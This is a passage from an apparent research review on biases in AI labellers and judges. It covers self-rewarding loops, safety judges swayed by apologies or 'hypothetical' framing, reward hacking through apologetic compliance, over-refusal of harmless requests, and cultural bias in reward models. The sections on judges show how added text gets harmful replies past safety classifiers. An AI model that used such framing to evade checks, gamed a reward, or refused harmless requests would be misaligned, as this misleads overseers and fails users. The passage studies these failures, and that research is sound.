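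The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, so it seemed to get better at labelling as well as answering. But the agreement test used answers written by people, so it could not show whether the model had come to overrate its own. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled over the same two rounds, which a preference for long answers would also explain. Yuan and colleagues described the growth in length as an open question and their results as preliminary.

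*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured self-bias, a problem that this test would miss. It defined self-bias as the difference between a model's rating of its own output and the output's actual quality. Six models revised their own work up to ten times and kept a revision only if they rated it higher than the previous version. For three of the models, a human annotator also rated translations from Yoruba before the first revision and after the last, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve.

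The rule for keeping revisions probably explains part of the increase. If a model's ratings contain random errors, keeping the highest-rated version favours versions that the model happens to overrate, even if its ratings don't generally favour its own writing. The same applies to a second experiment, in which models picked the best of up to 32 of their own translations. For the smallest Llama 2 model, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

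Xu and colleagues presented the second experiment as a test of self-rewarding, but neither experiment changed a model's weights. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites the study for the claim that self-rewarding training amplifies self-bias. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the more often a model selects among its own outputs, the more it overrates the one it keeps. An external evaluator that could see a reference translation reduced the bias, and the translations did improve with its feedback.

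### Why self-rewarding can work

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of such loops. Their labeller is simpler than a judge that writes evaluations. The reward for an answer is the log probability that the current model gives it, r(x, y) = log π(y | x). Inserted into the exact solution of the training objective, this reward makes each answer's new probability proportional to

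π(y | x)^(1+λ)

With only two possible answers and λ = 1, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4 over three rounds. An answer that starts at 20% falls to 6% and then to 0.4%. Each round makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so a trait's starting probability determines whether it takes over or disappears.

Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's uncertainty by κ₀, the average of 1/π(y* | x) over all prompts, where y* is the model's own most likely answer. They count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, the failure rate is at most of the order of

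1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. They assume that the model family contains the optimal solution. They also assume that, for every prompt in every round, the top answer's probability is at least c and its log probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ.

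The assumption about c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that remains. Further rounds can therefore improve the bound by a factor of two at most. Fu and colleagues define success as the model being confident in its own top answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a model that gives a biased answer with near-certainty counts as successful. They nonetheless describe the result as a theoretical safeguard against collapse, in which a flawed model might amplify its own biases.

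Experiments show that confidence can rise in this way while correctness falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy first rose and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in a model that evaluated its own solutions, and reports that giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented it. Both collapses occurred within a single long training run, so a self-labeller can fail without separate rounds of labelling and training.

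*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested a code model over repeated rounds of labelling and training. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected among them, and the model trained on 5,000 of the selected programs. When the model judged its own programs, its acceptance scores rose over the rounds, but it solved fewer benchmark problems. As it came to accept all programs about equally, the filter had less effect, and the process came closer to training on unfiltered output.

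Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code executable and sometimes slowed the decline. But the model ended up worse than it started in every version of the loop, even with fixed checks. Some of the damage therefore came from training on the model's own output, regardless of how that output was labelled.

### Whether biases compound across generations

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the general claim that biases compound across generations, with each new model embodying them more deeply than the last. The proposed mechanism is that people adopt a model's biases and then make decisions that can enter the training data for later models. In hiring experiments, participants largely adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased model. This is evidence that a model can influence people, but the experiments did not include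 training another model on the results.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's prior biases, meaning those it had before learning from the data. The proof assumes that the model learns from examples in an approximately Bayesian way.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examined bias in how a model associates occupations with gender. A model with 500 million parameters was trained for five rounds on short biographies it had written itself, with no labeller involved. After training, it was tested on how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. When each round continued from the previous round's model and the biographies began with a few words written by a person, this measure of inequality rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round,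 while general knowledge hardly changed. The measure reached 19.4 by the fifth round.

The other results are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies from examples, the measure peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth, when the model's score on the knowledge test had fallen to chance. A separate test of gender stereotypes compared how likely the model found each sentence in a pair. The share of pairs in which it favoured the stereotype did not rise steadily with either method, but the average gap in likelihood between the two sentences grew from 2.9 to about 4 with both. Proskurina and colleagues report that bias also grew when every round started from a fresh model, which seems at first to contradict the finding that traits rarely grow under imitation.

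The two studies may be compatible, because Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original model hardly had. A fresh model has little tendency towards such a trait and tends to lose it through imperfect imitation. A gender stereotype from pretraining, however, is present at every restart and can add to the bias already in the data. If this explanation is right, restarting protects better against traits acquired in post-training than against the values and stereotypes that labellers inherit from their base models.

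With labels, a trait compounds across generations only if a model that shows it more often also favours it more strongly as a labeller. Suppose the student that offers further help in 27% of its answers becomes the labeller for a fresh copy of the original model. At λ = 1, the new student exceeds 27% only if its labeller prefers the offer more than 60% of the time. If the labeller preferred it 65% of the time, the new student would offer further help in 32% of its answers. At 55%, it would do so in 23%.

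A bias towards familiar text would strengthen the labeller's preference, but how a model writes and how it judges don't necessarily change together. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that, during self-rewarding training, a model's judgements disagreed with the preferences implied by its own DPO training.

There is good evidence that a trait can build up when training continues from the previous round's student and the labels keep favouring that trait. It is plausible that labellers also become more biased with each generation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Testing the labeller after every round on pairs of answers that differ only in the trait would measure this directly, but none of these experiments did so.

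## Safety labels: errors about harm and refusal

A labeller rewards the student for harmful help when it marks a harmful answer as safe, and for refusing harmless requests when it marks those requests as harmful. The second error can lead to over-refusal, where the student turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process.

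When safety labels select the training data, a harmful answer labelled safe becomes an example for the model to imitate, and a harmless question marked as harmful may be paired with a refusal or left out of the data.

Even a fairly accurate labeller can produce many wrong refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the labeller judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will mark about 48 harmful prompts as harmful, along with about 48 harmless ones. If the developer attaches a refusal to every marked prompt, half of the refusals will train the student to refuse harmless requests.

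### Judges that mistake an apology for safety

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a labeller can come to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges from 2023 and 2024 for this bias and four similar ones. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models supplied the answers, and people decided which answer was safer in each of 2,303 pairs.

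The researchers then changed the answers in ways that should not affect their safety. They began the answer with an apology and a statement of refusal, cited a fake authority, ended with an offer to help further, had a model reword the answer at greater length, or swapped the order of the two answers.

In one test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of it and could declare a tie, which the researchers counted as correct. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points (the copy's win rate minus the original's; the paper's abstract gives 98). Eight other judges preferred it by at least 39 points. People did not judge the altered copies, and some might also see a slight difference from the originals. But the apology removes none of the harmful text, so a preference this strong is hard to justify.

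Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a more realistic test on the original pairs, in which the answers came from two different models. They added an apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. The effects were much smaller, because the answers now differed in other ways too, but with five judges the win rate still shifted by 10 points or more.

| Judge | Apology, identical answers (net points) | Apology, change in win rate (points) | First position, change in win rate (points) | Agreement with people |
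|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 | 66% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
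| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 | 69% |

Answer position had the largest effect on win rates. Shuffling the answers cancels that bias, but not a preference for apologies. The fake authority lowered win rates by up to 8 points, while wordiness and offers of help changed them by no more than 2.

Agreement with people was a poor predictor of robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority most often but still strongly favoured apologetic answers. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, but apologies hardly affected its judgements. A judge that favours apologetic answers will often agree with people anyway, because in ordinary data those answers are usually safer.

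Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges decide by majority vote. The most robust jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because some of the models' biases point in opposite directions. It was much less sensitive than a typical single judge, but apologies and position still affected it.

This may be because, as the table shows, two of the three jurors favour apologies and the third is nearly neutral, so no juror offsets the other two's preference. Position bias differs between jurors, with two leaning towards the first answer and one towards the second. A jury can cancel biases that differ between its members, but nine of the 11 judges shared the preference for apologies, so adding more judges of this kind would do little to remove it.

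### Newer judges

Later tests show that the apology bias is avoidable, although some recent judges still have it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, collected 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public benchmark of attacks on language models. Eight judges labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, first on its own and then with fixed text added before or after it. The researchers counted how often the added text reversed a correct verdict.

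Adding a brief refusal, followed by a remark that the rest was purely hypothetical, made GPT-4o mini pass 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously caught. The figure was 8.3% for Llama Guard 4, a model built for content moderation, and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive to a sentence presenting the material as part of a university course, which reversed 12.3% of its verdicts. Another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed its verdict no more often than when it saw the same reply twice.

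These reversals came mostly from bias rather than noise. Taking the majority of three GPT-4o mini judgments on each altered reply lowered the reversal rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent and let nearly all of the same replies through every time.

The errors also clustered by topic. The brief refusal reversed 46% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. A student trained on such labels might therefore become less safe on only some topics.

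GPT-4o mini appears in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. It favoured answers with an apology by 76 points when comparing otherwise identical answers, but similar text reversed only a fifth of its verdicts on single answers. This makes sense because even a slight preference can decide between otherwise identical answers, while a single verdict changes only if the answer was already close to the pass-or-fail threshold. Apology bias may therefore affect pass-or-fail labels less than preference labels, although the two studies used different answers and wording.

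The wording of the judge's instructions also affected how often reversals occurred. GPT-4o mini's original prompt already included a warning that a reply is unsafe if it begins by refusing and then supplies the details. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for harmful content, reduced reversals from 19.9% to 1.7%.

Instructions influence a judge less when they contradict its existing standard for what is unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, several definitions of safety. One allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited any mention of sexual content, and another prohibited even neutral information on sensitive topics. On one set of prompts, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only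 about 5% on average. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one.

The judges could understand the unusual rules. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The word "unsafe" seems to make them apply a boundary they learned in earlier training.

A labeller that applies its usual safety boundary instead of the developer's policy makes errors that a general accuracy test would not reveal. Suppose a developer builds an assistant for crisis counsellors and writes a policy that allows frank questions about self-harm. The labeller will mark some of those questions as unsafe. Those labels might be right for a general chatbot, but they would train this assistant to refuse questions from the counsellors it is meant to help.

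### What an apology bias could teach a student

None of these studies trained a student on the judges' verdicts, so the effect of an apology bias on a student is inferred from the optimisation formulas.

A student model can respond to a harmful request by refusing, complying openly, or apologising and then complying. Models do give the third kind of answer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7.1 million answers, uses LLM judges partly because simple rules cannot handle "safety-prefaced compliance".

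Suppose the starting model refuses 90% of harmful requests, complies openly with 9%, and apologises and then complies with 1%. The reward, which combines safety and helpfulness, is 1 for a refusal and 0.5 for compliance, with or without an apology. At an optimisation strength of λ = 10, training would reduce total compliance from 10% to less than 0.1%.

Suppose the labeller has an apology bias as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's. If two models are otherwise equal, a 15-point shift raises the win rate from 50% to 65%, equivalent to a bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. An answer that apologises and then complies now scores 1.12, slightly more than a refusal. At λ = 10, open compliance nearly disappears, but apologetic compliance grows from 1% to 3.6% of answers. At λ = 25, it reaches 18%.

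At λ = 10, the developer would see harmful answers fall from 10% to 3.6% and could easily conclude that the safety training had worked. The remaining harmful answers would also be the hardest to find, because nearly all would begin with an apology. An evaluation using the same labeller would miss some of them.

The outcome depends on whether the bonus raises the score of apologetic compliance above that of refusal. With a bonus of 0.3, apologetic compliance would score only 0.8, and its share would fall to about 0.15%. The experiments don't show which case is more realistic, because they did not isolate comparisons between an apologetic harmful answer and a genuine refusal.

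Pass-or-fail labels carry a similar risk on particular prompts. GPT-4o mini reversed its verdict in all three attempts on 14.4% of the harmful replies that began with a brief refusal. On such prompts, a harmful answer that begins this way gets the same safety label as a real refusal. If the reward also includes helpfulness, the harmful answer can receive a higher reward than the refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

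Some labels record whether an answer is a refusal, and the simplest way to produce them is to search for typical phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses this method for evaluation. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of ten phrases, including "i'm sorry", "i can't" and "advise against". An answer that says "I'm sorry" and then gives full instructions therefore counts as a refusal, as does one that says "I can't recommend this restaurant highly enough".

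If a developer used such a rule as a reward, the student could earn full credit on harmful prompts by adding an apology, and would lose credit on harmless prompts for expressing sympathy. Phrase matching can also misclassify refusals as unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues added "Here is the information you asked for" to the start of 287 refusals that a keyword judge had recognised, the judge marked all of them as unsafe.

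Language models do better, but their accuracy depends on how the developer defines a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the judgments of three automatic judges with those of people on answers to harmless prompts that sound harmful. Five graduate students judged 550 answers, 110 each. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

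Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached a kappa of 0.81 when instructed to judge compliance by strict criteria, and 0.48 when the criteria were looser. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, reached 0.60. With the looser criteria, Llama had been 98% accurate on a separate set of 120 answers, so a high score on one set of answers does not guarantee good labels on another.

Much of the disagreement came from what Kim and Kim call pseudo-compliance. These responses seem to comply but partly refuse, avoid the question or bury the answer in ethical warnings. The loose judge counted a response as compliant even if it refused and then offered generic suggestions. A student rewarded by that judge could learn to replace open refusals with vague advice, which would lower its measured refusal rate without making the student more useful.

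The human annotators worked from the same strict criteria as the judge, so the figure of 0.81 does not show that the strict definition is correct. Because only one person judged each answer, the study also cannot show how often people disagree.

Some answers neither fully refuse nor fully comply. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for answers that avoid harmful details but still help with the safe part of a request. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the paper's harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, but gave at least partly helpful answers to 99.7%. More categories also bring new disagreements. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges from different model families agreed substantially less often on borderline answers with three categories than with two.

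People also disagree about harm itself. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, had three people classify each of 1,000 answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain. With the uncertain cases excluded, the moderation model Llama Guard 3 agreed with individual annotators 77.7% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.5% of the time. Agreement was lower on misinformation. Llama Guard therefore looks about as reliable as a person, but agreement rates don't separate bias from noise.

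### Over-refusal from correct labels

A student can learn to over-refuse from a labeller that marks harmless requests as harmful. Correct labels can also cause over-refusal if the training data contain many refusals and few harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with suitable refusals. The models became much safer, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The rate varied greatly between benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B refusing 13% of the harmless prompts in one and 66% in another. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, so these rates include some misclassified responses.

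Their explanation begins with a single training step. If the model learns to refuse prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x)

where K measures how strongly an update for x also affects the model's output for x′. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. A model that learns to refuse questions about killing people therefore also becomes more likely to refuse questions about killing processes, even if every label is right.

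In the study, adding answered look-alikes to the training data helped unevenly. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic, compliance rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B, and fell slightly for the smallest model. When the researchers first trained the models to represent harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes differently, compliance on OR-Bench rose to between 71% and 85%. This supports their explanation, since the later safety training was unchanged.

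The structure of refusals in the training data can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, and changed only the structure of the safe answers. In one version, the answers began with a standard refusal and then explained the reason. In the other, they gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the first version complied with 39% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with 71% when trained on explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful prompts was 2% on one benchmark in both cases, but was higher on another with explanations alone, at 6% rather than 2%.

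In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the standard refusal only to answers to prompts that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the student complied with 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to take a good photo, compared with 88% to 90% when the refusals were tied to a different word or to no specific word. The student had learned to connect the word with refusal, even though every prompt that received a refusal was harmful.

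Preference training can produce the same problem. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used DPO to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In every pair, the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. If all the chosen answers are refusals, a rule that always prefers a refusal predicts every label correctly, and the student sees no examples in which refusing is wrong.

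One-sided data do not affect all models equally. With nearly 4,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in both parts of OR-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B was stable at first, but with 50,000 pairs it refused 35% of the harmless prompts in the main part and 70% in the harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed even with 100,000 pairs.

A few of the labels in this experiment may also have been wrong. The supposedly dangerous requests included questions such as "Why should guns be banned entirely?", which annotators did not always consider harmful. The larger datasets included extra prompts that the researchers had not labelled themselves. The results are good evidence that one-sided preference data can cause over-refusal, but they don't completely rule out that wrong labels contributed.

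### Over-refusal from wrong labels

Random errors on harmless prompts should do limited harm. If a labeller wrongly favours refusal on a random tenth of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the rest still teach the student to answer. The same number of errors can do much more damage if they all fall on prompts with the word "kill", because training will then reward refusal almost every time the word appears. The experiment with "shoot" suggests that students readily learn such a connection.

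A model that labels its own answers might also reinforce its existing caution. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) ranked a model's answers by the model's confidence in them, then trained it on the resulting preferences. After training on prompts from XSTest, GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original's 63.2% of the time. After training on mathematics or common-sense questions, the figure was close to 50%. The researchers conclude that the method reinforced cautious tendencies and probably improved safety.

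The 63.2% figure, however, reflects which answers GPT-4o preferred, not how often the model refused, and it was measured on XSTest, which also supplied the training prompts. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, and more caution is an improvement only on the harmful ones. If GPT-4o also favoured cautious answers to harmless prompts, over-refusal would have counted as progress. The study does not report results for the two kinds of prompt separately, so it provides only weak evidence that self-labelling causes over-refusal.

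Researchers would have to change only the safety labeller, keeping the prompts, candidate answers and student model the same, to measure the damage done by wrong labels. None of the experiments described here did this. Zhou and colleagues' two prompts for GPT-4o mini would be a convenient starting point, because one is much more sensitive to a brief refusal than the other. Researchers could train one student on each prompt's labels, then compare how often the two students comply with harmful requests, with and without an apology, and how often they refuse harmless ones.

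Wrong labels can also make the data one-sided. A labeller that mistakes harmless look-alikes for harmful prompts may remove the helpful answers to those look-alikes from the training data. The remaining labels can all be correct, but the data no longer contains the examples that would have taught the student the difference. Adding new look-alikes is less effective if the model that selects them makes the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues produced 15,000 training examples for this purpose and report that these substantially reduced over-refusal. But a language model decided which prompts were harmless enough to include, and people checked only the prompts in the test set.

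## Cultural preference labels: whose judgement the labeller reproduces

A labeller that treats a question about killing a Python process as dangerous is wrong, but on many other prompts people disagree because they hold different values. If a user asks whether to accept a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, advice that seems sensible to most people in one country may seem selfish to most people in another. The labeller still has to choose one response over the other, and the student learns the values behind that choice.

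### One label for two groups

Suppose answer A encourages the user to take a new job and answer B encourages them to stay in their current one. Of 100 annotators, 60 belong to a group that always prefers A and 40 to a group that always prefers B. The developer shows each pair of this kind to one annotator drawn at random, so A is chosen 60% of the time. The labels would look the same if all 100 annotators were undecided and each chose A 60% of the time. Unless the data record who gave each label, the developer can't tell whether the annotators disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

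In both cases A gets a bonus of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the starting model gives the two kinds of advice equally often, the student gives A 60% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 5 and 98% at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the smaller group gets the advice it prefers less than 2% of the time, although it supplied 40% of the labels. With 40 annotators from the first group and 60 from the second, the student would give B 98% of the time at the same λ. Labelling each pair by a majority vote of five annotators widens the gap, because A then wins for 68% of pairs.

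The example also complicates Xia and colleagues' definition of bias as a departure from human preferences. A labeller that prefers A 60% of the time matches this pool exactly but matches neither group within it. Anyone who calls a labeller biased on such questions therefore has to say which people they are comparing it with.

### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with a softmax. Elle then measured how close these percentages came to the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

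The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67 and reached 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. People with strong political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models share the opinions of less educated Southerners. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly even percentages, which will be closest to the answers of whichever group is most divided. Groups with strong convictions would then rank low, whatever those convictions were. The results were also less consistent across models for education (0.42) than for income, so the education finding is less certain.

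Elle found no common direction in the seven models' stereotypes. One test item describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that one of them confessed. Two of the models tended to choose the stereotyped answer to such questions, while two others tended to choose "unknown". All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so current labellers may behave differently.

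*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer labellers, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used pairs of answers that take opposite positions on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, authority and similar subjects in many countries. When given no information about the user, the labellers leaned strongly towards secular values. They also preferred long and confident answers. Some of this lean may come from the base model, like the difference between Llama and Gemma in how they rank words about personal goals and relationships.

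### Cultural knowledge and superficial cues

A labeller can also misjudge an answer because it knows too little about a culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a new benchmark, CARB, which covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and idiomatic language. The labeller picks the one suitable answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. The best labeller, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

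CARB can show whether a labeller responds to cultural content, but not whether it represents disagreement within a country, because the benchmark allows only one correct answer per culture. For 100 examples each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, the researchers changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. In other versions, they kept the fact but removed the name, reworded the answer or translated it. The best labellers' scores changed most when the fact changed. Weaker labellers' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so these labellers may reward an answer for naming a culture rather than for describing it correctly.

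In another test, Zhang and colleagues left the prompt in its original language and scored the same answer in ten languages. How much the scores varied depended on the labeller and the language of the prompt. One reward model's scores were fairly consistent with Chinese prompts, while two others gave higher scores to answers in English. Some variation is reasonable, since a person who writes in Arabic usually wants an answer in Arabic. If both candidate answers are in the same language, an equal bonus for that language cancels out. A preference for English does harm when the candidates differ in language, because the student may learn to answer in English when the user wrote in another language.

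Training on cultural examples improved the labellers. A small Qwen judge rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB after it learned to write down cultural criteria before choosing. Most of this gain probably came from the data, because an existing judge of the same size rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on the same examples.

### When annotators in different countries disagree

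Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked whether people in different countries agree on what counts as bad behaviour by an AI system. They recruited 60 annotators, five from each of 12 countries. Each annotator read 31 short scenes and decided whether the AI showed, partly showed or did not show a certain fault, which produced 1,860 labels. One scene concerned *usog*, a folk explanation of illness in the Philippines. The AI rejected it as a medical cause but helped the user keep a record for a doctor, and annotators had to decide whether this help endorsed the belief.

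The scenes addressed 11 underlying questions, such as whether practical help endorses a delusion. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of them and gave opposing labels on four. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter than the others about scenes that invoked a stereotype.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.633 with the countries' majority labels, where the weighting gives partial credit for near misses. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.631 and gave the majority's label 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues report that the judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did. If such a judge supplied training labels, the student model would learn much the same standard for every country.

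Each country had five annotators, so one person can change the majority. A language model also adapted the scenes to each country, so some of the differences between countries may come from the scenes rather than the annotators. Judges agreed best with annotators in countries where the annotators agreed with one another, such as Nigeria. Part of the judges' apparent error is therefore disagreement among annotators within a country, which no single label can reproduce.

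*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that whole groups can disagree, because its annotators all judged the same material. Five American and five Chinese annotators used a five-point scale to answer an evaluative question about each of 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings. Many Americans, for instance, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Agreement was high within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The study deliberately included many images likely to divide the groups, so this figure doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

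Six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then rated the same images. Their ratings differed from the American annotators' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03. One reason for the gap was that the judges rarely gave a rating of 1 or 2, and the Chinese annotators were more lenient than the American ones on most of the disputed images. A judge that rates everything highly can therefore appear to favour the culture with the more lenient annotators. In preference labels, this tendency cancels out because it raises both answers' scores equally. But Lee and colleagues found that part of the gap remained when they reduced this effect, and that part could still influence which answer is preferred.

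### Asking a labeller to take another point of view

A labeller that reproduces one group's judgement can be told to judge as a member of another group, but this had only tiny effects when Elle tried it. Elle added a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer. Most models matched the target group better without the added text. On a test of stereotypes, the added text made two reward models more likely to prefer the stereotype and one less likely.

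Prompted judges respond better, but not completely. When Lee and colleagues told the image judges to adopt an American persona, five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese annotators on Chinese images. Adding sample ratings from real annotators did not correct this bias and sometimes strengthened it.

A labeller given only a cultural label has to guess what the person wants. Ghate and colleagues instead supplied about 200 statements of the user's actual opinions and four style preferences. The best labeller's accuracy rose from 42% without this profile to almost 75% with it. When the prompt contained only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. The researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under that condition, which partly explains the 99%. Still, the lower accuracy with the full profile suggests that labellers have trouble finding the relevant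 opinion in a long profile. When values and style conflicted, labellers tended to follow style.

A developer who wants labels that reflect a particular group should therefore give the labeller specific views relevant to the prompt, rather than the name of a country. The developer still has to collect those views from people. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, compared language models' simulations with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture in the prompt brought the simulations closer to the participants, but the simulated people were less diverse than the real ones, and their views disproportionately reflected certain subgroups.

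### How well researchers can measure Western bias

Many studies have concluded that language models hold Western values. A common method gives a model ten questions from international value surveys and plots its answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis of this map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how precise such positions are by asking 12 models the same questions repeatedly, with different random seeds and 30 versions of the system prompt. For each model and question they calculated

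(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of a model's answers across seeds and prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the average answers across models. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%), and for GPT-4o it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

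The objection is strong against claims that a particular model resembles a particular country or that one model is more Western than another, but weaker against the claim that models share a bias. If all 12 models answered 8 where a country's average is 3, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be very high, even though the models' answers would obviously be far from that country's average. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map in fact landed in its self-expressive half, including those from Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed.

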